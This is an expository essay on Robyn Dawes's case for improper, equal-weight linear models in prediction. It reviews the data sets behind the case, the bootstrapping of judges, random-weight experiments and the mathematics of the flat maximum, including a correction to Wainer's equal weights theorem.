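# Improper linear models: Robyn Dawes's case for equal weights, and what it implies for counting evidence instead of updating by Bayes' rule

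## What Dawes claimed

An improper linear model predicts an outcome by adding up a few relevant measurements, with weights that are not calculated from past cases. Usually every measurement gets the same weight. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the American psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that such models predict better than trained experts do, and often about as well as a formula with carefully fitted weights. He was taking up a dispute that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had started in 1954 over whether clinicians, admissions committees and parole boards should use their own judgment or a fixed rule to combine what they know about a person.

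A physician once asked Dawes whether an improper linear model could predict how well the physician and his wife got along. Dawes thought of a very crude one, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. As a student in Missouri, his colleague John Howard had helped collect records in which one partner from each of 42 couples kept count of both. Only two of the 30 couples who were happy by that partner's account argued more often than they had sex, whereas all 12 unhappy couples did. The sign of the difference therefore classifies 40 of the 42 couples correctly, compared with 30 if every couple is called happy.

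Howard and Dawes repeated the exercise at the University of Oregon with 27 people, who kept the two counts and rated their happiness on a seven-point scale. The correlation between the difference and the rating was .40. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Its square is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, here 16 per cent.) Neither count on its own had a statistically significant correlation with happiness. The result is weak evidence because, in a sample of 27, a correlation has to reach about .38 to pass the usual test of significance, and the 95 per cent interval around .40 runs from nearly zero to almost .7. The sample also included few unhappy couples. Business Insider's *A successful marriage comes down to this simple formula* reports 23 happy couples and three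 unhappy ones, and says the sign of the difference correctly classified all of them.

Two other studies got similar results in 1977. For *Marriage*, Edwards and Edwards had married students in Missouri chart sex and arguments every day for at least three months. Couples with more sex than arguments described their marriage as happy, and couples with more arguments described it as definitely unhappy. In marriages that people called "tolerable", both rates were very low, with sex slightly ahead. In Texas, B. Thornton found a correlation of .81 among 28 couples, twice the Oregon figure. Dawes was suspicious of that number because Thornton had collected the happiness ratings after the couples had done their counting, so people could read their own tally before they judged their marriage. One woman decided to divorce after noticing that she was fighting more than loving. A rating that already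 reflects the tally will correlate with it, so Oregon's .40 is the safer figure.

### Cues, weights and the two kinds of model

Psychologists call the two counts *cues*, or predictors: measured facts from which someone predicts something else. The thing to be predicted, here the happiness rating, is the *criterion*. A linear model multiplies each cue by a number, its weight, and adds the results:

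prediction = (weight 1 × cue 1) + (weight 2 × cue 2) + …

In the marital model, the weights are +1 for lovemaking and −1 for arguments. The *validity* of a model or a human judge is the correlation between the predictions and the criterion.

A *proper* linear model uses the weights that best predict the criterion. These weights usually come from regression, which takes a set of cases with known outcomes and finds the weights whose predictions correlate most highly with those outcomes. Because regression fits chance features of those cases along with the real pattern, the correlation in the same cases overstates how well the weights will predict new ones. *Cross-validation* corrects for this. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes its simplest form, which is to derive the weights from one sample, apply them to a second, and report the correlation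 in the second.

An *improper* linear model gets its weights by some method other than fitting them to the outcome being predicted. The modeller may set them equal, choose them by intuition, generate them at random, or derive them from an expert's past judgements. Equal weights of +1 or −1 on cues that share a common scale are called *unit weights*, and most of Dawes's case rests on them.

Without a common scale, the variable with the larger spread can dominate the sum. Dawes asks the reader to compare two applicants to a graduate school. Applicant A has a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard admissions test, and an undergraduate grade point average (GPA) of 3.3. Applicant B has 680 and 3.7. Adding the numbers gives 753.3 against 683.7, so the grades have almost no effect on the comparison. Standardising corrects this by subtracting the average from each score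 and dividing by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Dawes gives only the ranges for viable applicants, 500 to 800 on the test and 3.0 to 4.0 for grades. Suppose that the averages are the midpoints, 650 and 3.5, and that the standard deviations are a quarter of each range, 75 and 0.25.

| | GRE | GPA | Standardised GRE | Standardised GPA | Sum |
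|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 750 | 3.3 | +1.33 | −0.80 | 0.53 |
| Applicant B | 680 | 3.7 | +0.40 | +0.80 | 1.20 |

A scores 0.93 standard deviations higher than B on the test and 1.6 lower on grades, so B wins comfortably with unit weights. A wins only if the test counts for more than about 1.7 times as much as grades.

By 1977 the psychology department at Oregon was using a rule of that sort to screen applicants. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that the department added the average GRE score to 100 times the GPA. That gives A 1,080 points and B 1,050. On the assumed spreads, one standard deviation is worth 75 points on the test and 25 on grades, so the rule weights the test three times as heavily. Anyone who adds measurements in their raw units has chosen weights, knowingly or not. Dawes regretted that he and Bernard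 Corrigan had not spelled this out in an earlier paper, and called equal weighting of unstandardised, incomparable cues "nonsensical". The marital model doesn't need standardising because both cues are counts of events over the same period.

### Why a crude sum should work

Dawes's explanation begins with what experts do well, which is knowing which facts to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Much of the expertise has therefore gone into the model before anyone adds anything up. In Dawes's example, a chess grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert does, but knows which ones to consider. The journalist Tim Harford (2026) remarks in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that Dawes could have tried to predict marital happiness from rainfall in Nigeria, which would have been just as simple but useless.

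Dawes argued that people are bad at putting facts together. His best illustration is a study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. Pathologists rated each patient's biopsy on nine features and also rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had about zero correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did predict survival modestly. So the pathologists had seen something relevant in the biopsies but failed to reflect it in their overall ratings.

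Two things could explain why judges do worse than a simple sum. Few people who read applications know how GRE scores and grades are distributed, or how well either predicts success, and without that knowledge they can't sensibly weigh 70 GRE points against 0.4 of a grade point. Judges are also inconsistent. Dawes lists fatigue, headaches, boredom, and the strength of the last few applications as causes. A sum always gives the same total for the same cues.

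This much would justify using some kind of formula. The case for an *improper* formula also requires that the exact weights matter little as long as their signs are right. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" to describe how weights some distance from the best ones still predict nearly as well. As late as 1971, he thought that a linear model of an expert's judgements did better than the expert because it distilled the expert's wisdom. He dropped that explanation after trying random weights, with only the signs fixed in advance, and finding that on average they did about as well as the weights from the models of experts.

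All of this depends on a condition that Dawes calls *conditional monotonicity*. A cue meets it if a higher value of the cue always points towards a higher value of the criterion, whatever the values of the other cues. In Dawes's example, a higher score on the schizophrenia scale of a personality test makes a diagnosis of psychosis more likely, and a higher score on the depression scale makes it less likely, however the psychiatric patient scores on the other scales. The relation need not be a straight line. Dawes and Leonard Rorer simulated models that were curved but conditionally monotone, and found that straight-line approximations reproduced their output closely. A cue whose best value is somewhere in the middle fails the condition, but it can usually be made to meet it by recoding it as the distance from that best value.

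No single weight is right for a cue whose direction depends on another cue, such as a drug that helps patients with one form of a disease and harms patients with another. Equal weights are also more vulnerable than fitted ones to mistakes about a cue's direction. With enough data, a regression will correct a wrong sign, but a unit weight will keep it because unit weights are set without using the outcomes.

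Dawes recommends improper models for two situations in which a good regression isn't possible. In the first, there are too few cases. Regression weights then vary widely from sample to sample, and he estimates that they may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue to beat unit weights on new data. In the second, nobody can measure the criterion. An admissions committee might want to predict something like "professional self-actualization" over a whole career, but no one has a good definition of it, and collecting the records would take at least twenty years. But it may still be fairly sure that self-actualization goes with intelligence, past accomplishment and, Dawes adds, the "ability to snow one's colleagues". The committee can use test scores, grades and letters of recommendation as proxies for these traits, standardise them and add them up.

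### Three claims that often run together

People cite Dawes for at least three claims: that formulas beat experts, that equal weights beat experts, and that equal weights match fitted weights. The evidence for these claims differs and appeared at different times.

The finding that formulas beat experts comes from Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked whether a clinician combining data informally predicts better than a rule based on past frequencies, when both have the same data about a person and the same short list of possible outcomes. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses that the comparison is of average accuracy across many cases. Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. According to the extracts from the book in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954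 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, rescored that exception as a tie because of an error in its statistics. In 1954 Meehl was more careful than some of his later admirers. He thought a sweeping generalisation premature because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis.

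That equal weights beat experts is a stronger claim, since the formula is cruder. It too has roots in Meehl's book. Pollock's extracts show that of fifteen studies with several cues, only seven used efficiently fitted weights. In the other eight, the researchers set the weights by judgement or another rough method. The oldest was a 1928 parole study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who scored 21 facts about each prisoner as 0 or 1 and added them up. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. According to Grove and Meehl, prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many men unclassified. Dawes added a direct comparison of equal weights with judges and with fitted formulas across five data sets, which he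 set out in 1972 and returned to in 1979.

The claim that equal weights match fitted weights is the least secure of the three as a general statement, and Dawes attached conditions to it. He wrote in 1972 that it is best to fit the weights by regression when a reasonable sample of known outcomes exists. Equal weights had beaten cross-validated regression in some of his data sets, but he called this an anomaly caused by having too few cases for the number of cues. In another of his data sets, on telling neurosis from psychosis, cross-validated regression had a validity of .46, compared with .34 for equal weights and .28 for the average clinician. Grove and Meehl also found, across 136 studies, that weighted formulas gave the best results and that simple schemes such as unweighted sums of raw scores did worse. But Dawes had warned against adding raw scores, so this is weaker evidence against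 standardised unit weights than it looks.

None of these comparisons involved a person updating beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how many times more probable the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In 1979 Dawes compared equal weights with regression and with human judges, and the word "Bayesian" appears in his paper only in the title of a work he cites. Elsewhere he grouped Bayesian methods with formulas rather than with human judgment. His 1972 bulletin mentions them beside regression as a way to make statistical predictions, and in 1993 Dawes and colleagues recommended a Bayesian technique for revising a formula's weights as new results come in. A person who judges a hypothesis by counting the items for and against it is still using unit weights, but Dawes left open how close such a count comes to the Bayesian answer.

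## The data sets behind the claim

Dawes's figures for equal weights come from five comparisons that he and Bernard Corrigan published in 1974 and he tabulated again in 1979. In each one, people had made predictions or ratings for many cases whose outcomes the researchers knew, so Dawes and Corrigan could calculate how well various weighted sums of the cues would have predicted the same outcomes.

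### Patients, students and ellipses

The largest comparison involved distinguishing neurosis from psychosis. Paul Meehl had collected the personality-test results of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics across the United States. The test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), gives a profile of 11 scores, most of which measure how closely a person's answers resemble those of patients with a particular disorder. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, some of them still students, rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Their ratings were compared with each patient's diagnosis, which was based on fuller information. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explains that Meehl chose this problem because clinical lore held that the two groups differed in the *pattern* of their scores. If so, a sum that treats each score separately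 should have been a poor substitute for a clinician's judgment.

Two more comparisons used 90 first-year graduate students in psychology at the University of Illinois. The criterion was their grade point average at the end of the year. The ten cues included aptitude scores, college grades, other students' ratings of traits such as extraversion, and the students' own ratings of traits such as conscientiousness. In a study published in 1971, Wiggins and Kohen had 80 other Illinois graduate students predict the grades from these cues. Later, 41 graduate students at the University of Oregon predicted the same 90 people's grades from the same cues.

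The fourth comparison covered 111 graduate students whom the Oregon psychology department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. In the spring of 1969 the faculty rated them on a scale from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). Dawes's three cues were the student's GRE score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the undergraduate college. The judge was the admissions committee, whose members had rated the applicants before admitting them.

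The last comparison was a laboratory experiment that Yntema and Torgerson published in 1961. They showed people ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and greyness, and asked them to estimate each one's value. The experimenters calculated each value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the levels of the three features. People learned the true value after every estimate.

| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights (average) | Unit weights | Cross-validated regression | Best possible weights |
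|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 cues) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges (90 students, 10 cues) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges (the same 90 students) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings (111 students, 3 cues) | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Ellipses (3 cues) | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

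All the figures are validities. The last column gives the correlation that regression weights achieve on the cases they were fitted to, which is the highest any weighted sum could reach on those cases.

Unit weights predicted better than the average judge in every row. Averages can hide outstanding individuals, but none of the 80 Illinois judges did better than the unit-weighted sum, and neither did any of the Oregon judges. Five of the 29 clinicians did, the best with a validity of .39, but none of the 29 matched the regression. A university vice-president once told Dawes that his research only proved he had used poor judges, and these individual results give that objection little support.

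### Models of the judge

The second column of figures comes from a procedure called bootstrapping in the older literature. A judge rates many cases. The researcher then runs a regression that predicts the judge's *ratings* from the cues, and uses the resulting formula in the judge's place. Henry Wallace, later Franklin Roosevelt's vice-president, suggested in 1923 that a linear model could reveal what a corn judge was thinking.

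The procedure needs no data on outcomes. Goldberg's example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who assesses callers by telephone and only occasionally finds out what happened to them. Nobody there can fit weights to outcomes, but a researcher can fit them to the psychologist's assessments. This does not explain how a formula copied from a person could predict better than that person.

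Goldberg tested this with Meehl's 29 clinicians. In 25 cases, or 86 per cent, the model of the clinician had a higher validity than the clinician. (Dawes gives the number as 26.) The average difference was small, with a validity of .31 for the models and .28 for the clinicians. The models largely kept their advantage when Goldberg built them on some of the profiles and compared them with the clinicians on the rest. When he used half the profiles to build the models, 86 per cent of the comparisons still favoured the model. When he used only a tenth (86 profiles), 72 per cent did.

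To explain the gain, Goldberg used an equation that splits a judge's validity into two parts:

validity of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best weighted sum of the cues, and Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. G is the correlation between the two sums. C is the correlation between the first sum's errors in predicting the diagnoses and the second sum's errors in predicting the ratings, so it reflects any valid use the judge makes of patterns that a weighted sum can't express. The validity of the judge's *model* is G × Rₑ.

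For the typical clinician, G was .68, Rₑ .46, Rₛ .77 and C .08. The first part of the equation comes to .24 and the second to .05, for a total of .29 (the actual average was .28, and the difference is due to averaging and rounding). The model scores .68 × .46 = .31. Replacing the clinician with the model therefore gains .07, because the model applies the clinician's weights consistently, and loses .05, because it drops whatever valid insight the clinician had into patterns. So the clinicians did have some of the skill attributed to them in clinical lore, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy slightly more than that skill raised it.

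Averaging the clinicians' ratings helped more than modelling the clinicians. The average of all 29 ratings had a validity of .35, a little above the .34 of unit weights, while a model of that average had a validity of only .33. Averaging many people's ratings already cancels most of their individual inconsistency, so the model had little left to remove. The drawback is that all 29 clinicians have to read every profile.

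Wiggins and Kohen found a much larger effect. For all 80 Illinois judges, a model of the judge predicted grades better than the judge did. Average validity was .33 for the judges and .50 for the models. Dawes reported in 1972 that models of the Oregon judges did better than the judges in 40 of 41 cases.

In 1979 Dawes knew of one published exception, a 1976 study of bankruptcy prediction by Robert Libby. Libby gave 43 loan officers, 16 from small banks in Illinois and 27 from large ones in Philadelphia, five financial ratios for each of 60 firms. He asked them which firms had gone bankrupt within three years of the financial statements; half of the firms had. The officers classified 44.4 firms correctly on average, compared with 43.3 for their models. The difference was small but statistically significant, and 77 per cent of the officers did better than their own models. Libby suggested that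 his judges may have been unusually skilled, and that bankruptcy is a more reliable criterion than most.

Goldberg replied in the same year that many of the ratios had highly skewed distributions. A few firms with extreme values can then shift a regression line substantially, while a loan officer may well treat a very high ratio as little different from a high one. Goldberg rescaled the ratios to make their distributions roughly normal, rebuilt the models, and got the opposite result, with 72 per cent of the models now doing better than the officers. The same officers and firms can support either conclusion, depending on how the analyst scales the ratios. Goldberg's rescaling is reasonable, but it also relies on the kind of human expertise that Dawes always said the formula needed.

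Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly. Nine officers did better and three did equally well. He called the ratio the simplest improper model of all, although a model with only one cue has no relative weights to set. He doesn't say how he chose the ratio. Kim and McLeod (1999), in *Expert, linear models, and nonlinear models of expert decision making in bankruptcy*, give Libby's side some support. They found that linear models missed part of the valid strategy their experts used, and that the most accurate expert predicted better than every model, linear or not.

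Few other tasks seem to produce such an exception. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that modelling a judge improves the judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. But by Goldberg's equation, a judge with no valid linear strategy has a G of about zero, so a model of that judge also has a validity of about zero. Some of the pathologists in Einhorn's Hodgkin's study gave severity ratings that ran in the wrong direction, and models of the pathologists would probably have been as useless as their ratings. Dawes reports no unit-weight result for those patients, so the study can't show that equal weights would have worked as regression did.

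### Ten thousand sets of random weights

In 1971, Dawes still believed that a model of an expert's judgments distils the expert's wisdom. Testing this idea requires comparing the model with formulas that use other weights. Comparing it only with the expert can't show whether the expert's weights have any special merit, because any formula would be more consistent than the expert.

Dawes asked a research assistant to build models with random weights. The assistant first standardised the cues and reversed them where necessary, so that a higher value should mean a higher criterion. For each cue, the program then drew a number from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and used its absolute value as the weight. It did this 10,000 times for each data set. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution gave essentially the same results.

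The table shows how little the experts' weights added. On average, random weights did better than the judges' models in three rows and worse in two, neurosis (.30 against .31) and the ellipses (.84 against .89). The 1972 bulletin says random weights did better throughout, which its table contradicts. In 1979 Dawes wrote only that they did about as well. The ellipse task was also the only one in which people got immediate feedback on every estimate, so it is not surprising that they had learned something about the weights there.

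The random models started with every sign chosen in advance, so their success doesn't show that the experts knew nothing. A regression on a judge's ratings takes its signs from the judge, and if the judge reads a cue the wrong way round, the model copies the error. This may partly explain why the Oregon judges' models scored .43 when random weights scored .51 on the same students. The experiment does undermine the idea that models of experts succeed by capturing the experts' finely tuned weights, because consistency and roughly correct signs are enough to explain most of the models' advantage.

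Unit weights did better than the average random model in all five rows, and Dawes gives a mathematical reason for that. Take M standardised cues and add them up. The covariance of the sum with the standardised criterion is the sum of the cue validities. The variance of the sum is M, one for each cue, plus the correlations between all pairs of cues, with each pair counted twice. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives the validity of the unit-weighted sum:

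r = (sum of cue validities) / √(M + M(M − 1) × mean intercorrelation)

Suppose that ten cues each correlate .30 with the criterion and .20 with one another. Their sum then has a validity of 3.0 / √(10 + 90 × .20), or .57. If the cues correlated .50 with one another, the validity would be only .40, and if they were perfect copies it would be .30, the same as for a single cue. The denominator can't exceed the number of cues, because the mean intercorrelation can't exceed 1. The validity of the sum therefore can't fall below the average validity of the cues, provided that this average is positive.

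The same reasoning applies if the cues are themselves predictions. Suppose the 10,000 random models are the cues, and their predictions are averaged. The weights for each original cue came from the same distribution, so their averages are about equal across cues, and the averaged prediction amounts to the unit-weighted sum. Its validity is therefore higher than the average validity of the random models.

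The table's figures for the ellipses can be checked exactly. According to Goldberg, two of the features had six levels and one had five, giving 180 combinations. If the levels are numbered from 1 upwards and every combination appears equally often, the features correlate .58, .58 and .52 with the value and zero with one another. The unit-weighted sum then has a validity of 1.68 / √3, or .97. For three uncorrelated cues with weights drawn as Dawes drew them, the average validity is half the sum of the cue validities, or .84. Both results agree with the table.

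The proof has a small gap because the averaged predictions weight the cues exactly equally only if the cues overlap evenly. With very uneven overlap, the rule can fail. For example, with one perfect cue and ten copies of a nearly useless one, unit weights have a validity of about .100, while the average random model has about .104. Such cases are contrived and the difference is tiny. Dawes also reports only averages, which matters more in practice. A single random model can put nearly all the weight on one cue, which for the ellipses would mean a validity below .6.

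### Weak points in the table

Dawes could calculate the admissions committee's validity of .19 from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. The 95 per cent interval around .19 runs from about −.24 to .56, which includes the figures for both unit weights (.48) and regression (.38). The comparison also puts the committee at a disadvantage, because every student in the sample had already been admitted, largely on the strength of the committee's own ratings. Those ratings therefore varied less among the students than among all applicants, which usually lowers a correlation, most of all for the measure used for selection.

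The ellipse data are rather weak evidence about prediction in general, because the value follows from the three features by a known formula with no noise in it. The formula consists entirely of products, yet a plain sum of the features correlates .97 with the value and captures 94 per cent of its variation. This is because all the levels are positive and raising any feature always raises the value, so the example does show how a sum can stand in for a more complicated rule when the cues are conditionally monotone. But the .97 doesn't depend on anything the participants did. There is also some doubt about the human figures, because Goldberg attributes the .84 and .89 to one subject, whereas Dawes's table presents them as averages.

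Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 to using correlations at all, because a correlation doesn't account for the harm done by mistakes such as turning away a good student or misdiagnosing a patient. Dawes replied that a department with a fixed number of places needs to rank its applicants correctly, and that a correlation reflects ranking well. This is a good answer for admissions, but for diagnosis he said only that the critics had named no cost function that would favour the clinicians. A clinic still has to decide at what score to call a patient psychotic, and a sum of standardised scores doesn't supply that cut-off.

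The table's five rows provide fewer than five tests of the claim that equal weights match *fitted* weights. The two rows on grades use the same 90 students, and their figures are identical in every column to the right of the model of the judge. They therefore provide two tests of human judges but only one of unit weights against regression. The ellipse row has no cross-validated figure in the 1979 version, though the 1972 version gave .97, a tie. That leaves three data sets about people. Unit weights did better than regression in two of them and clearly worse in the third.

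Neither win is decisive. Among the Illinois students the margin was .60 to .57, which is too small to mean much in a sample of 90. Regression also required estimating ten weights there, with at most nine students for each. For the faculty ratings the margin was wider, .48 to .38. The regression weights came from half of the sample, about 55 students, or 18 for each of the three cues, which is within the 15 to 20 that Dawes thought regression needs. A shortage of cases is therefore a less convincing explanation for regression's loss here than in the Illinois data. Luck may be a better one, because a correlation of .38 in a test half of 55 students has a standard error of about .12.

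Unit weights did worse than regression in the largest data set, which has 861 patients and is more than seven times as large as either of the others. There, regression accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in diagnoses and unit weights for 12 per cent. Dawes lists regression's correlation of .46 both as the cross-validated figure and as the best possible one. In Goldberg's paper, it is the correlation for weights fitted to all 861 patients, so it slightly overstates regression's accuracy. With so many patients and only 11 scores, the correction should be only about .02, which would leave regression well ahead.

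That loss may be due less to equal weighting itself than to applying it to all 11 scores. Goldberg had earlier devised a formula that adds three of the MMPI scores, subtracts two others, all with a weight of one, and ignores the remaining six. Its validity in the same 861 patients was .44, almost as high as the regression's and higher than any of the 29 clinicians'. The formula isn't a pure case of unit weighting, because Goldberg used known diagnoses to derive it, and leaving a score out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. But adding weak cues at equal weight can lower validity considerably. If five uncorrelated cues together have a validity of .44, adding six useless ones at the same weight reduces it to .30. MMPI scores correlate with one another, so this is only a rough guide to the actual drop from .44 to .34. Dawes raised the problem at the end of his 1972 bulletin, where he asked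 how weak a cue can be, or how much it can overlap with the others, before adding it at equal weight makes the prediction worse.

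## Why weights matter little even when the best ones are known

Dawes's question about weak and overlapping cues is part of a larger question about how much accuracy a prediction loses when its weights are wrong. A shortage of data complicates the answer, because regression can then only estimate the best weights. But even when someone knows the best weights exactly, equal weights often predict almost as well, though they can't do better.

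Take two standardised cues, X and Y, and two people who disagree about them. One thinks that Y deserves twice the weight of X, and the other thinks the reverse. Their predictions contain the same two parts:

X + 2Y = 1.5 × (X + Y) − 0.5 × (X − Y)

2X + Y = 1.5 × (X + Y) + 0.5 × (X − Y)

Suppose one prediction is 2X + Y and another is X + 2Y, where X and Y are standardized cues. Both give the same weight to the sum of the cues, and they differ only in the sign of the weight they give to the difference, X − Y. If the cues are uncorrelated, the sum and the difference have equal variance, but the sum has three times the weight and so contributes nine times the variance. The two predictions therefore correlate .80, which is Dawes's example. If the cues have a correlation of r with each other, the predictions correlate (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r). At r = .5 the difference between the cues shrinks, and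 the predictions correlate .93. They correlate only .50 at r = −.5, and they are uncorrelated at r = −.8.

The equally weighted sum, X + Y, is a compromise between the two predictions. It correlates .95 with each of them when the cues are uncorrelated, .98 when the correlation between the cues is .5, and .87 when it is −.5.

Multiplication converts these figures into accuracy. If the best weighted sum has a validity of R, and another weighted sum of the same cues correlates ρ with it, the other sum has a validity of ρ × R. This holds because the best sum's prediction errors are uncorrelated with every cue. For example, if X + 2Y is the best sum and has a validity of .50, X + Y has a validity of .47 when the cues are uncorrelated.

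The same rule shows how flat the maximum was in Dawes's data. The validity of unit weights divided by the validity of the best weights gives the correlation between the two weighted sums. That correlation is .87 for the Illinois grades, .89 for the faculty ratings and only .74 for the psychiatric patients.

Dawes took the term "flat maximum" from Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. Geometry shows why the maximum is flat. If we draw the weights on X and Y as an arrow, X + Y points at 45 degrees and X + 2Y at about 63. For uncorrelated cues, the correlation between two sums is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Cosines fall slowly at first, so an error of 10 degrees reduces the correlation by less than 2 per cent, and one of 20 degrees by 6 per cent. If both weights are positive, the best arrow lies between 0 and 90 degrees. The arrow for equal weights is then at most 45 degrees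 away from it, so the correlation between the equal-weight sum and the best one is at least about .71.

### More than two cues

With more cues, equal weights have more room to go wrong. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth worked out the worst case in 1975. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives their result for k cues that all have the same correlation r with one another:

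minimum squared correlation = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

It assumes that none of the best weights has the opposite sign to the one expected. The minimum occurs when a single cue deserves all the weight and the unit-weighted sum includes k − 1 others that it should have left out. Taking the square root gives the lowest possible correlation between the unit-weighted sum and the best one:

| Number of cues | r = −.1 | r = 0 | r = .3 | r = .5 |
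|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .67 | .71 | .81 | .87 |
| 3 | .52 | .58 | .73 | .82 |
| 5 | .35 | .45 | .66 | .77 |
| 10 | .10 | .32 | .61 | .74 |
| 20 | – | .22 | .58 | .72 |

(Twenty cues can't all have correlations of −.1 with one another.) The minimum falls as the number of cues grows, but for positively correlated cues it levels off at the square root of r.

In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks proved that, with enough positively correlated cues, almost any two weighted sums give nearly the same predictions. Each cue reflects partly something that all the cues share and partly something of its own. In a long sum the shared parts add up while the separate parts largely cancel, so every such sum mainly measures what the cues share. Suppose two people each pick their weights at random between zero and some maximum. With ten cues that correlate .30 with one another, their predictions typically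 correlate at about .94, and with fifty cues at about .99. If the cues are uncorrelated, the correlation between the predictions stays near .75 however many cues there are.

The two results are compatible because Einhorn and Hogarth describe the worst case and Wilks a typical one, in which no cue deserves most of the weight. According to *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998), the rank order of candidates hardly changes under Wilks's conditions, so an employer who hires from the top of the list need not worry about the weights. Psychologists who build tests held a similar view before they had the proof. De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, quote J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1936 that weighting "is not worth the trouble".

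A formula in Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, covers the ground between the typical case and the worst one. For standardised cues, the squared correlation between the equal-weight sum and the best sum is roughly

1 / (1 + v² × (1 − α))

Here v, the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their mean, measures how unequal those weights are. The other term, α, measures the internal consistency of the cues and equals k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is now the mean correlation between cues. If the best weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, v² is one third. Ten cues with a mean correlation of .30 then have an α of .81, and the equal-weight sum has a correlation of .97 with the best one. If the ten cues are uncorrelated, α is zero and the correlation is .87.

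Rozeboom warns that this holds only on average, because the same mean correlation can come from very different patterns. Suppose the ten cues form two clusters of five, with correlations of .675 within a cluster and zero between clusters. The mean is still .30. If the best weights are nearly four times as large for one cluster as for the other, v² is still one third, but the correlation drops from .97 to .87 because the ten cues behave like two uncorrelated ones. Anyone who relies on having many cues should therefore check how many different things they measure.

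### Wainer's equal weights theorem

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*, estimated the loss from replacing the best weights with equal ones. He assumed k uncorrelated, standardised cues, a standardised criterion, and best weights spread evenly between .25 and .75. According to his theorem, replacing all of these weights with .5 gives an expected loss of less than k/96 of the criterion's variance, or about 2 per cent for two cues.

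The proof starts with a single cue and draws on Bert Green's work on how sensitive predictions are to their weights. If the best weight is b and someone uses a instead, the two predictions differ by (b − a) times the cue. Because the cue has a variance of 1, the variance of the prediction errors rises by exactly (b − a)². Small mistakes in the weight therefore add very little error, which Green called the "flabbiness" of regression. In his example, a cue correlates .9 with the criterion and explains 81 per cent of the variance. Its best weight is .9, but any weight from .8 to 1.0 still explains at least 80 per cent.

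With several uncorrelated cues, the losses add up. The expected loss per cue is the average of (b − .5)² when b is equally likely to lie anywhere between .25 and .75. Wainer integrated the squared error over that interval and got 1/96, but he did not divide by the interval's length, which is one half. The correct average is 1/48, the variance of a uniform distribution of that width, so the expected loss for k cues is k/48. Wainer made the same mistake in averaging over Green's example, where the interval is .2 wide and the printed loss of .00067 should be .0033.

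Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, reports that J. E. Laughlin found Wainer's error and showed that the loss is twice the stated figure. Laughlin's comment appeared in 1978, but McClelland was still quoting a loss of 2.1 per cent for two cues that year. The correct figure is 4.2 per cent.

The corrected loss is twice as large but still small, so this mistake alone doesn't refute the argument. Under Wainer's assumptions, each cue explains 13/48 of the variance on average, and equal weights lose 1/48 of the variance per cue. Equal weights therefore keep 12/13 of the variance that the best weights explain, and the equally weighted sum has a correlation of .96 with the best weighted sum.

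A more serious problem is that the theorem covers few situations. Four cues that each explain 13/48 of the variance would together explain 108 per cent of it, which is impossible. Rozeboom proved that Wainer's premises allow three cues at most. Even with three, many combinations of weights within the range are impossible, since three cues with weights of .6 would also explain 108 per cent. The theorem therefore does not apply to the ten grade cues or the 11 MMPI scores in Dawes's data.

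Wainer suggested a way round this, which was that the same result holds for any range of weights .5 wide. That is true of the absolute loss. But the smaller the weights are, the less there is to lose, and the same absolute loss takes a larger share of it:

| Best weights lie between | Variance explained per cue | Loss per cue | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| .25 and .75 | .271 | .021 | 8% |
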